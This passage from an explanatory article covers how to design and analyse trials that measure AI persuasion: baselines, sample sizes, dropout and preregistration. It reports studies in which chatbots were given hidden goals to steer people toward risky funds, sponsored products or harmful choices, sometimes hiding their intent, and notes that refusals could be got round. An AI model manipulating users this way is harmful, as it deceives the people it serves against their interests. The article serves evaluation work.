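The interaction also depends on the scale. Only 25 per cent of the chosen people would have accepted the claim without the message, so there were few left to persuade. The message persuaded a net one in five of those to reject it (5 out of 25), compared with one in ten among random people (6 out of 60). The model's choice of people therefore slightly reduced its influence in percentage points, but doubled it as a share of the people still open to persuasion. Both results are correct, but the first is useful for counting extra rejections and the second for judging how well the messages work on the people left to convince.

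### How many people it takes

For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. Detecting a rise from 75 to 80 per cent takes about 1,090 people per group, or about 4,400 across four cells. Even then, an estimated rise of 5 points would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.5 to 8.5 points.

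Random contact would require a much larger survey than a withheld-message control. If the chatbot messages one resident in ten, the 5-point effect averages only 0.5 points across its whole group, and the evaluator would have to survey about 300,000 residents. With a withheld-message control, the evaluator surveys about 2,200, although the chatbot has to look through about 22,000 residents to pick them.

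The interaction is harder to detect because all four cells add noise to its estimate. Detecting a 5-point interaction would take about 10,500 people in total, or 2,600 per cell, and detecting the 1-point interaction in the table would take a total of about 260,000. A trial of ordinary size can therefore show that a model influences the people it chooses, but often cannot show whether choosing them helped.

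*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a machine-learning workshop paper, gives a rule of thumb that detecting an interaction takes about four times the sample needed to detect a main effect. That holds if the interaction is as large as the main effect, but an interaction half as large takes sixteen times the sample.

The guidelines also recommend a stricter threshold than usual, p < 0.005, for new causal claims about AI, though they allow some relaxation for replications and very large preregistered trials. This threshold raises the sample needed to detect the 5-point effect to about 1,850 people per group. Their advice to plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when a field has no benchmarks suits persuasion less well. A rise from 75 to 80 per cent is only about 0.12 standard deviations, so a trial planned on that advice, with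 at most 300 people per group, would probably miss it.

### From answers to an estimate

The simplest estimate is the difference in means between the two groups. Random assignment alone makes it unbiased, and the other methods mainly make it more precise.

Adjusting for prior belief is usually the most useful of these. The evaluator fits a regression of the final answer on the group and the first answer. Let r be the correlation between first and final answers within a group. Adjustment multiplies the sample required when using final answers alone by 1 − r², while subtracting the first answer from the final one multiplies it by 2(1 − r). When r is 0.8, these factors are 0.36 and 0.40, so both methods greatly reduce the required sample. When r is 0.4, they are 0.84 and 1.2, so subtraction makes the estimate less precise. Costello and colleagues used regression adjustment, but they admitted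 only people in the middle of the scale, which probably weakened the correlation and so reduced the gain. The evaluator should adjust only for things measured before random assignment, because something measured later, such as trust in the chatbot after the conversation, may be part of how the conversation changed people's answers.

Psychologists who study advice often use another measure, weight of advice:

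weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who first rates the danger at 60, reads advice of 90 and settles on 75 has moved halfway to the advice, a weight of 0.5. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, studies typically report a mean weight of about 0.3. That mean can combine people who ignore the advice, people who adopt it fully and people who choose the midpoint.

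The measure is undefined when the advice equals the person's first answer, because the denominator is zero and keeping one's view is indistinguishable from following the advice. This happened in 2.33 per cent of answers in *Belief Revision and Delusions*, where the researchers chose the advice before they knew what participants thought. Such cases would be common with a chatbot that is good at finding people who already agree with it, and dropping them would discard the evidence that it had selected those people.

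Even when the formula works, it does not include Y(0). The resident who moved from 60 to 75 might have done so because of the news. Weight of advice measures how far people moved towards the advice, so without a control group it is only a before-and-after comparison on a different scale.

A small gap between the first answer and the advice can also produce extreme weights. If the first answer is 88 and the advice is 90, a final answer of 94 gives a weight of 3. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* changes weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) does the same after dropping cases where the gap is less than five units. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* excludes weights above 2 or below −1.

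Moving out-of-range weights to the nearest end of the range can make noise look like influence. Suppose people start at 50 and ignore advice of 60, but their answers randomly move up or down by 10 points with equal chance. Half get a weight of 1 and half get −1, so the correct average is 0. Changing the negative weights to 0 raises the average to 0.5.

Weight of advice is also a poor way to compare people a model chose with people chosen at random. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* reviews studies in which people gave less weight to advice further from their own first answer. People whom a model chose because they nearly agreed with it would then show a higher weight of advice for that reason alone. For yes-or-no answers, researchers instead use the "switch fraction", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*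 (2025) describes as how often people change their first answer to adopt the AI's. Like weight of advice, it excludes everyone who agreed from the start.

*Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena* (Rebholz, Biella and Hutter, 2024) proposes replacing the ratio with a regression that estimates the weights people give to different information. This avoids dividing by tiny gaps, but a causal claim still needs a comparison with people who did not get the advice. For measuring manipulation, the difference in means is easier to interpret and has fewer ways to go wrong.

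### When people quit, or the model refuses

When people who disagree with a chatbot leave early, the standard remedy is intention-to-treat analysis, in which the evaluator counts everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, even someone who closes the chat after one line. This works only if the evaluator also gets that person's final answer, so everyone should get the survey, even if they don't finish the conversation.

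Some people will still not answer. In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 people in each group, everyone in the group without a message answers, and 75 per cent reject the claim. In the messaged group 900 answer, and 720 of them, or 80 per cent, reject it. If all 100 missing people accept the claim, the true rate is 72 per cent, and if all reject it, the rate is 82 per cent. The effect could therefore be anything from −3 to +7 points, although comparing only the people who answered gives +5. An evaluator can narrow that range only by tracing the missing people or by making assumptions about them.

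Costello and colleagues found no difference in dropout between their two groups. This is reassuring but doesn't rule out bias from dropout, because a chatbot promoting a theory might drive away sceptics while one debunking it drives away an equal number of sympathisers. Their intention-to-treat sample for the fourth experiment includes everyone who completed the study, so it accounts for cases where the model refused to argue but not for people who quit.

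Refusals considerably lowered the average effect. In the experiment that required accurate arguments, the model failed to promote the theory in 14.8 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. The average rise of 4.6 points includes these conversations, which implies a rise of roughly 8 points where the model did as instructed. The higher figure is closer to what the model could do if someone got round its refusals.

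The higher figure is not directly comparable with the figure for all debunking conversations, because the model may refuse to promote the least plausible theories. Costello and colleagues handled this much as the ghost-ad researchers did. For each debunking conversation, they worked out whether the model would have complied if asked to promote the theory instead, then compared only conversations where it would have complied either way. Promotion was still about 3 points weaker than debunking, though this analysis was exploratory.

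The guidelines for AI trials recommend intention-to-treat as the main analysis and, as a check, an estimate of the effect on people who used the AI. The formula for people reached by a message gives such an estimate, assuming that being assigned to the chatbot has no effect on people who never use it.

### What else can go wrong in a trial

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists other threats to a trial's conclusions. Several apply directly to persuasion, although the paper's examples mostly concern whether AI helps people work better. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves studies.

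Contamination occurs when people in the control group get the treatment anyway. For example, a resident who receives no message might ask a different chatbot whether the water is safe, which would usually make the measured effect too small. The guidelines recommend tracking what people in both groups actually use. If neighbours are likely to talk to each other, the evaluator can randomly assign whole streets instead of individuals. With 20 residents per street and a correlation of 0.05 between neighbours' answers, the trial then needs almost twice as many people for the same precision.

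The model may change during the study. The guidelines advise fixing the version, but evaluators who access a model through a company's servers cannot always do this. Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro while Costello and colleagues were still collecting data, so their Gemini result is an average over two models.

Participants may also guess what the researchers want and oblige. Randomly assigning which side the chatbot argues does not remove this effect and may enlarge it, because obliging participants will move towards whichever side they hear. Costello and colleagues reply that previous research found little of this behaviour in online experiments. They add that promoting a theory changed people's stated beliefs much more than their willingness to post about it, whereas someone eager to please would presumably change both. This is decent evidence against a large effect, though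 some participants might oblige only by moving a slider, which takes less effort than writing a post, even a mock one.

### When nobody can toss the coin

Sometimes a trial is impossible because the system is not in use yet. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for predicting how a new recommender, a system that picks items such as videos or news stories, would change its users' tastes. The researchers start with records of what an older recommender showed people and what they chose. A neural network estimates each person's current preferences from their history. A separate formula, which the researchers assume they know, turns those preferences into the probability that the person chooses each item on offer. The researchers train the network until these probabilities fit people's actual choices.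 They then simulate the same people using the new recommender, one choice at a time, and track how their preferences change.

Measuring a recommender's influence requires an estimate of Y(0), the preferences people would have developed without it. One approach is to show people items at random and call the resulting changes in their preferences "natural" shifts. This removes the system's ability to steer people, but a random stream of videos still influences them, and few people would choose to watch one.

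Carroll and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. One recommender, trained to maximise long-run engagement, shifted users' preferences far from where they began. The researchers scored it partly by how much users would have valued the items they chose if their tastes had shifted naturally. The true score was −1.09, but the method estimated +2.05, making the most manipulative system look much less harmful than it was. The method still ranked that system below one trained to avoid such shifts, so it seems better suited to comparing recommenders than to measuring their influence.

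The method works on real people only if three conditions hold. The formula linking preferences to choices must be roughly right, although the method held up well in one test with a somewhat wrong formula. The old records must come from recommenders varied enough that the new one does not lead people into situations missing from the network's training data. The records must also include everything that influenced both the old recommendations and the changes in people's tastes, as with any statistical adjustment used in place of an experiment.

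The records may also start too late, after an earlier system has already partly shaped users' preferences. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analysed a mathematical model of a recommender that treats tastes as fixed while its suggestions gradually change them. In their model, a system that mostly repeats what has worked can polarise its users, and one that experiments more polarises them less. Experimenting also produces the varied records that Carroll and colleagues need.

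Researchers can also use a forecast in place of a control group. On Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum, people post an opinion and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) gave language models part of each discussion and asked how likely the original poster was to change their opinion. With this forecast as a baseline, the researchers tested whether adding the tactics in a reply improved the prediction. Conceding points and showing empathy were associated with more deltas, while challenging the poster's arguments and changing the subject were associated with fewer.

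Those patterns show influence only if two assumptions hold. First, the forecast must equal the chance of a delta without the reply. But the model was asked whether the poster would change their mind at all, so a good forecast already accounts for likely replies. The forecasts were also poor, scoring slightly worse than giving every discussion the average success rate, even after Freeborn and colleagues rescaled them. Second, the choice of tactic must be unrelated to how persuadable the poster is, once the forecast is taken into account. That seems unlikely, because people probably concede more when the other side is already softening. The researchers also warn that forum members choose to be there because they are open to persuasion, that deltas don't capture small or private changes of mind, and that using language models both to forecast outcomes and to label tactics risks circularity.

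A forecast made mid-conversation is more useful if the evaluator can randomise the next step. The model would record its forecast and write its reply, and the evaluator would then send either that reply or a neutral one at random. The forecast would no longer have to be accurate, because its errors would be about the same in both groups. The evaluator could adjust for the forecast in the same way as for a prior belief, and a more accurate forecast would reduce the number of people the trial needs.

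## What should the AI be compared with?

Every persuasion trial subtracts one group's answers from another's, so its result depends as much on the comparison group as on the AI. Suppose an evaluator randomly divides the town's residents into six groups. One group talks to a persuasive chatbot, and 60 per cent of that group end up rejecting the claim that their tap water is safe. The chatbot's measured effect could be from 5 to 25 percentage points, depending on which other group the evaluator uses as the baseline.

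| What the comparison group gets | Reject the claim | Chatbot's effect | What the effect measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | +20 points | The whole encounter, including the novelty of being contacted |
| A chat with an AI about holidays | 41% | +19 points | What the chatbot says about water |
| A leaflet with the same slant | 52% | +8 points | What the chatbot adds to one-sided text |
| The same chatbot, told only to be helpful | 35% | +25 points | The instruction to persuade |
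| A human canvasser arguing the same side | 55% | +5 points | The chatbot's advantage over a person |

Each of the five effects correctly answers a different question. Comparison with the helpful chatbot gives the largest effect because, in this example, the helpful chatbot reassures some residents who would otherwise have rejected the claim. Comparison with the leaflet gives a small effect because the leaflet is persuasive too. The leaflet's own effect is 12 points (52 − 40), and subtracting that from the evaluated chatbot's 20 leaves 8. An evaluator who had only the leaflet group for comparison could not tell whether the effect was 8 points because the chatbot was weak or because the leaflet was strong.

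Chance can also serve as a baseline, but only if the target is chosen at random. Suppose the operator randomly picks one of five water filters for the chatbot to promote. Even without promotion, a buyer's favourite would have a one-in-five chance of being the filter picked, so the baseline is 20 per cent. If the operator chooses the filter deliberately, 20 per cent is the wrong baseline, because the operator may choose one that half the town already prefers.

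For a claim about capability, meaning whether a model can change beliefs at all, the best baseline is usually a chat with an AI about an unrelated topic. Both groups then take the same surveys, spend a similar amount of time and talk to an AI. Using a slanted leaflet as the baseline would understate the model's capability by the amount that the leaflet itself persuades.

An AI's added risk is the harm it causes beyond what people already face, so it should be compared with whatever it would replace or compete with. That might be an advert, a canvasser or an ordinary chatbot not told to persuade. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI models with standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than the adverts, with Claude models the most persuasive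 and Grok the least. This comparison covers only the effect per person. A chatbot no more persuasive than a canvasser could still add risk if it talked to a thousand times as many people.

To show that AI is better than people at persuasion, a study needs human persuaders who work with the same audience, topics and medium. It also helps to include a control group that chats about an unrelated topic, since an AI could do better than a person even if neither changes many minds.

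### One-sided text as the baseline

Akbulut and colleagues compared two versions of a chatbot, both built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with cards that favoured one side and imitated sources people might consult. The public policy cards looked like summaries of opinions from top Google results, and the finance cards gave analysts' views of a safe fund and a risky one. The health cards carried reviews of two invented supplements, supposedly from focus group members. Each participant saw three favourable reviews of the promoted supplement and three critical reviews of its rival.

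Both versions of the chatbot had a hidden goal, such as getting people to put more money into the risky fund. The researchers call the version instructed to use manipulative cues "explicit steering" and the other "non-explicit steering".

The researchers used each participant's first answer to decide which of two outcomes to measure. People who began opposed to the promoted side could "flip" by crossing the midpoint of the 0–100 scale. People who began neutral or on the promoted side could "strengthen" their belief by moving at least halfway to the end of the scale. This sorting creates no selection effect, because participants gave their first answers before seeing any cards or chatbot. But it discards information, because a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip and a move from 5 to 45 does not.

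The percentages below follow from the counts and odds ratios in the current version of the paper, which corrects a filtering error.

| | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped, public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Flipped, finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Flipped, health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Strengthened, public policy | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Strengthened, finance | 17% | 42% | 49% |
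| Strengthened, health | 58% | 50% | 59% |

In public policy and finance, both chatbots changed significantly more beliefs than the cards did. In health, the explicitly steered chatbot flipped more people's beliefs than the cards did but strengthened only slightly more. The other health chatbot strengthened significantly fewer beliefs than the cards. It was less persuasive than a set of reviews, but this does not mean it weakened anyone's belief.

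Akbulut and colleagues note that the AI may have looked weakest in health partly because the health cards changed more beliefs than the cards in the other two domains. They suggest that reviews from focus groups may have appealed to participants more than analysts' views or search results. The percentages fit the idea that the cards affected the comparison. The explicitly steered chatbot flipped the beliefs of 55 per cent of people in health and 49 per cent in public policy, yet its measured effect was about 9 points in health and 18 in policy.

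The researchers also suggest that the model's safeguards on health topics made its conversations less engaging. Participants rated the health chatbots as less knowledgeable, less helpful and more repetitive than the others. Both explanations may be true. A group that chatted about something unrelated would have helped separate the two explanations by showing how many people in each domain flip without hearing any argument.

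Changing the baseline also changes the ranking of the domains. Compared with the cards, the explicitly steered chatbot had its largest effect on flips in finance (30 points), followed by policy (18) and health (9). Compared with the other chatbot, its effect was largest in health (14 points) and only about 3 points in each of the other domains. Manipulation may not account for all 14 points, because participants also found the explicitly steered health chatbot more knowledgeable and helpful than the other one.

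### What the cues and countries can show

To measure propensity, the researchers had a language model search the public policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. It found at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of responses under explicit steering and in 8.8 per cent under non-explicit steering. Yet the two chatbots changed beliefs at nearly the same rate, so more than tripling the share of responses with cues made little difference.

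The 8.8 per cent also means that the non-explicit group encountered some manipulation. Comparing the two chatbots therefore estimates the effect of more manipulation, which may be smaller than the effect of any manipulation compared with none. A cleaner baseline would be the same model with no side to argue. Akbulut and colleagues tried this with simulated users, and a model told only to help the user decide used cues in 1.9 per cent of responses. Steering produced far more cues in the simulated conversations than in the real ones, so that figure is only a rough guide to how often such a model would use cues with real people.

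Some cues were associated with more belief change and others with less. Nobody randomised the cues, so these associations are weaker evidence than the comparison between groups.

Akbulut and colleagues found large differences between India and the two Western countries, and concluded that results from one region may not apply in another. But their tests combined the chatbot groups with the card readers. Indian participants might sign more petitions whatever they read, which would make the countries differ even if the AI had the same effect in each. To show that the AI's influence varies by country, the researchers would need to measure the difference between the chatbot and card groups within each country, then compare those differences across countries.

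### What an odds ratio leaves out

Akbulut and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the share of people who have it divided by the share who don't, or p / (1 − p). An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's.

An odds ratio of 2.25 could mean that an outcome rose from 10 to 20 per cent, because the odds rise from 0.11 to 0.25. It could equally mean a rise from 50 to 69 per cent, because the odds rise from 1 to 2.25. The AI changed the outcome for 10 people in every 100 in one case and 19 in the other. To convert an odds ratio into a rate, a reader needs the baseline rate, p₀:

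p₁ = (OR × p₀) / (1 − p₀ + OR × p₀)

This ambiguity affects the study's own results. For non-explicit steering in public policy, the odds ratio was 1.25 both for signing a petition and for donating part of a bonus. But signing rose by about 5 percentage points, from 34 to 39 per cent, while donating rose by about half as much, from 12 to 15 per cent.

Readers can also mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of rates. In finance, the rate of strengthened belief nearly tripled under explicit steering, from 17 to 49 per cent. The odds ratio was 4.76, which could be misread as nearly five times as many people. Akbulut and colleagues give the counts for every group in an appendix, so readers can check the rates. If a study reports only odds ratios, readers can't tell how many people the AI influenced.

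### A petition matched to each person's view

The petition measure raises another problem. After the policy conversations, participants could sign a petition they believed came from a real civic group, but the researchers always offered one that agreed with the participant's final view. Someone who still opposed a policy after the chatbot argued for it would therefore see a petition against it.

Under explicit steering, 40 per cent of participants signed. That figure alone is weak evidence of influence, because the researchers had matched each petition to the participant's views. Random assignment accounts for this matching, because the card readers also got petitions that matched their views. Of the card readers, 34 per cent signed, so talking to the chatbot instead of reading the cards increased signing by almost 7 points.

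Random assignment cannot show whether the extra signatures favoured the chatbot's side. Suppose each group has 100 people, half of whom end up on the promoted side. Among the card readers, 17 people sign for that side and 17 against. Among the chatbot users, 17 sign for it and 23 against, because the chatbot annoyed some opponents into signing. Total signatures rise from 34 to 40, so anyone who counted them all would mistake a backlash for persuasion.

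The paper also describes the measure as signing a petition aligned with the model's goal. If the researchers counted only those signatures, a backlash could not inflate the result. But the count could rise because more people ended up agreeing with the chatbot, even if they were no more willing to act on their views than the card readers were. An evaluator could avoid both problems by offering everyone a petition for each side and reporting the two sets of signatures separately.

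The financial task similarly let participants stake a bonus on their own final portfolio, whichever fund it favoured. The share who did so was 52 per cent with the cards and 62 per cent with explicit steering. People may have become more confident in their choices without moving towards the fund that the chatbot promoted.

### Human persuaders

Early comparisons with people used written arguments. According to Axios' *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* (2024), researchers at Anthropic compared arguments of around 250 words on 28 topics. Readers rated their stance on a claim before and after reading an argument, and the researchers measured the change. Arguments written by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus model did not differ statistically in persuasiveness from those written by people.

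As a control, Anthropic used arguments against indisputable facts. Hardly anyone changes their mind about the temperature at which water freezes, so any change in participants' answers would be a sign of carelessness or a wish to please the researchers. This control does not measure how much views on a contested question would have changed without the argument.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used a more informative control. Across four preregistered experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated a position on British policy, talked to an AI or a human persuader, and then rated the position again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. Compared with that group, the AI models raised agreement by about 13 points on a 0–100 scale.

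| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The human debaters had several advantages. They included four world champions, and they chose the policy positions and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The best persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. For the coached round, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their earlier conversations. Coaching raised their effect by only 1 point, which could easily be due to chance.

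Random assignment is harder with human persuaders because they have to be free to talk. Hackenburg and colleagues used software to assign people to an AI or a human as they arrived, while both kinds of persuader were online. Running the human conversations on a different day might have drawn a different audience. People assigned to a human were still less likely to get a partner, which could have left the more patient ones in the human group. The researchers report that the lower match rate did not change who was analysed, and that neither it nor the longer wait altered the AI's lead.

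After matching, between 3.5 and 5 per cent of people left without giving a final answer. In two of the experiments, the dropout rate differed between groups. The researchers removed extreme answers from the groups with fewer dropouts and recalculated the lead, and the AI was still ahead.

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the human debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The experiment's rules may have widened this gap, because people could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. So the researchers also tested the AI with limits on length and speed, which brought its replies to an average of 55 words and 92 seconds. Under these limits, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

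Which comparison is fairer depends on the claim. To estimate the added risk from AI in text conversations, an evaluator should leave the AI at full speed, since that is how people would use it. The limited version better tests whether an AI is more persuasive with the same number of words, and it provides no evidence that it is. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to the amount of information it delivers. Removing the limits raised the number of checkable claims from about 12 to 37 per conversation, but it also changed the pace and length of the replies, so the additional claims may not fully explain the lead.

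In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI, a professional canvasser or, in the control group, an AI on a neutral topic. Relative to the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, so the AI was more than three times as effective. This ratio can't be calculated without the control group. For example, if people would have given an average of 40 pence anyway, the average donations would be about 61 and 47 pence, and someone who compared only those averages would think the AI was 1.3 times as effective.

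The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity, but they could only use text in the experiment and might do better in person. When the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, leaving the AI ahead by 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

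### Products promoted by lottery

A shopping experiment shows how useful chance can be as a baseline. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, invited American e-book readers to choose a book, which the participants expected to receive. Software randomly marked one in five of the books shown as sponsored. In the first of two studies, 1,209 people shopped in one of three ways:

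- **Search with placement:** a search engine put sponsored books at the top of each page of results.
- **Chat with placement:** a chatbot showed the sponsored book first but used the ordinary description of every book.
- **Chat with persuasion:** the same kind of chatbot, with the same placement, had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books.

Participants chose a sponsored book 22.4 per cent of the time with search, 26.8 per cent with the neutral chatbot and 61.2 per cent with the persuasive one.

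As with the water filters, the lottery sets the baseline at 20 per cent, regardless of each reader's tastes. Promotion by the persuasive chatbot raised the share of sponsored choices 41 percentage points above that baseline.

The neutral chatbot gives a more specific comparison because it had the same interface and placement as the persuasive one. The 34-point difference between the two is therefore the effect of the instruction to persuade. Search and the neutral chatbot differed by only 4 points, which was not statistically significant, so the study gives little evidence that chatting without persuasion steers people more than a search engine does.

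The second study tried two variations on the persuasive chatbot. With a warning and a visible "Sponsored" label, 55.5 per cent still chose a sponsored book. When the researchers instead told the chatbot to hide its intent, 40.7 per cent chose one. This study used different people and ran about two weeks after the first ended, so comparing these figures with 61.2 per cent relies partly on the two groups being similar. The comparison with 20 per cent doesn't rely on that, because every session had a fresh lottery.

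The persuasive chatbots often added caveats about rival books or described them flatly, and few participants noticed any bias. The instruction to persuade changed which book people chose, but those who talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead.

In a real shop, an advertiser would choose which products to sponsor and could match them to each customer. Salvi and colleagues expect such matching could make persuasion stronger. It would also make chance useless as a baseline, since customers might have chosen many of the matched products anyway.

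### Helpful advice and public deliberation

A chatbot without a persuasive goal can still change people's minds, which complicates its use as a baseline. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants discussed the decisions with one of three versions of GPT-4o. The neutral version was instructed to act in the user's interest. The second had a hidden aim of steering people towards a harmful option, and the third had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics.

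In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3 per cent of cases with the manipulative version, 41.5 per cent with the manipulative version that also had the tactics, and 12.8 per cent with the neutral version. For the financial scenarios, the results section gives 61.4, 59.6 and 28.3 per cent, but the abstract gives 62.3 per cent for the basic manipulative version and 35.8 per cent for the neutral one. The abstract's figures would reduce the difference between those two versions from 33 points to about 27. The difference is large on either set of figures, and the extra tactics did not increase it.

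But the neutral version also influenced people. In the financial scenarios, people switched to the best option in 31.7 per cent of cases after talking to it, compared with 5.3 per cent for the basic manipulative version. The difference in harmful choices therefore combines the harm done by one chatbot with the help given by the other. If 45 per cent of people would have switched to a harmful option after thinking the decision over alone, then by the results section's figures, the manipulative version raised that rate by about 16 percentage points and the neutral version lowered it by about 17.

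That total is the relevant measure for someone who would otherwise have used an honest assistant, but it overstates how far the manipulative version moves people from where they would have ended up alone. Sabour and colleagues acknowledge that their neutral version may have had its own biases, since some of its users also switched to harmful options. A group that reconsidered the decision without a chatbot would show how many people switch anyway.

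A baseline can also set a standard for good influence. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) takes its baseline from deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced material, question experts and discuss an issue in small groups. The researchers collected the average opinion changes on 65 proposals from four such polls held between 2019 and 2023. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models. Three-quarters discussed one of the polls' topics, and the rest chatted about travel.

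On average, people's opinions tended to move in the same direction after they talked to the AI as opinions had in the polls. The travel group showed no such pattern, so the discussion of policy seems to have caused it. The polls cannot serve as a control group because they involved different people in earlier years, and the benchmark uses simple before-and-after changes, which may include the effects of events outside the discussions.

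However, the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed in the polls but not after the AI conversations. The spread of opinions also fell in the polls and rose slightly with the AI, although the rise was not clearly different from the travel group's. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may be more likely than people with opposing views to tell users what they want to hear, but they did not test this.

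If an AI shifts people's opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll, that is some evidence that its influence is benign, but a chatbot could produce the same shift by frightening people. A different shift doesn't prove harm either, because the AI may have supplied a relevant fact that the poll's participants never heard. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend examining large differences one at a time and advise against training models to match the polls.

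## What should be fixed before the data are collected?

The tap-water chatbot's measured effect ranged from 5 to 25 percentage points, depending on the comparison group. An evaluator who chooses that group after seeing the results can therefore choose which effect to report. The same problem arises if they wait until then to choose the survey question, whom to exclude from the analysis or when to close the survey. Preregistration guards against this because the evaluator publishes a dated record of the hypotheses, design and analysis before seeing any data, and readers can compare it with the final report.

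### How open choices produce false effects

Suppose a chatbot has no effect at all. A single test at the 5 per cent significance level will still find one 5 per cent of the time. With 20 independent tests, the chance that every one correctly finds nothing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so

P(at least one false positive) = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

Five survey questions, two comparison groups and two rules for removing inattentive participants allow 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 analyses of one trial. If there were no real effects, 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent threshold would have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result. These analyses share participants, so they are not independent and the true chance is lower. It would be about 42 per cent if every pair of test statistics had a correlation of 0.5. A reader who sees only the one significant result will assume the chance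 was 5 per cent.

Even an evaluator who runs only one analysis has more than a 5 per cent chance of a false positive if they would have chosen a different analysis had the data looked different. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths. Checking the results early also raises the chance of a false positive, to about 14 per cent if the evaluator tests after each fifth of the sample arrives and stops as soon as the result is significant.

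A developer testing its own model may hope to find no effect, and leaving the choice of test open until the data are in also makes that result easier to get. Suppose the chatbot does change beliefs, and each of 20 independent tests has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. The chance that at least one test misses it is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 per cent. The developer could report only that test and call the model safe.

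A simple correction for multiple tests is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a threshold of 5 per cent becomes 0.25 per cent, which keeps the chance of any false positive at 5 per cent or less. But readers can apply the correction only if they know how many tests there were, which a registration records.

### What to lock

| Decision | What an evaluator could do if it stays open |
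|---|---|
| Quantity estimated | Report the effect on everyone or on the people the model chose, whichever suits |
| Baseline | Compare the chatbot with silence to make it look strong, or with a slanted leaflet to make it look weak |
| Direction argued | Count movement either way as success |
| How targets are chosen | Redraw the list after a disappointing first batch |
| Primary outcome | Pick among beliefs, petitions and donations |
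| Exclusions | Drop the people whose answers spoil the result |
| Stopping rule | Stop at a lucky moment |
| Model version and prompts | Run several and report one |

An evaluator who commits in advance to testing only for a rise in rejection can use a one-sided test, which needs about a fifth fewer people for the same power. This is usually a poor choice for studying manipulation, because a one-sided test cannot detect a message that backfires.

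Evaluators should write exclusions as computer code as well as in words, because the two can differ. *Science* published an expression of concern about a well-known 2024 study in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan writes that the researchers had told the journal that the manuscript and the published analysis applied the screening criteria inconsistently. This made some of the reported values hard to reproduce, though it does not make the finding wrong.

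The plan should give the model's exact version, since companies release many versions under one label, such as "GPT-4". It should also give the settings that control randomness and length, the dates of access and the full text of every prompt. It should say what the researchers will do if the company replaces the model halfway through, or if the model refuses to argue its side. If another AI system will grade the transcripts, the plan should include that system's version and prompt too.

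### When another run costs pennies

Most of these details come from a template that *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes for studies that replace human participants with AI systems. Trials with people are slow and expensive, which limits how many versions a researcher can try. With AI participants, a researcher can run another version in seconds. Ordinary AI benchmarks are just as easy to rerun, but their fixed questions and standard scores leave researchers fewer choices.

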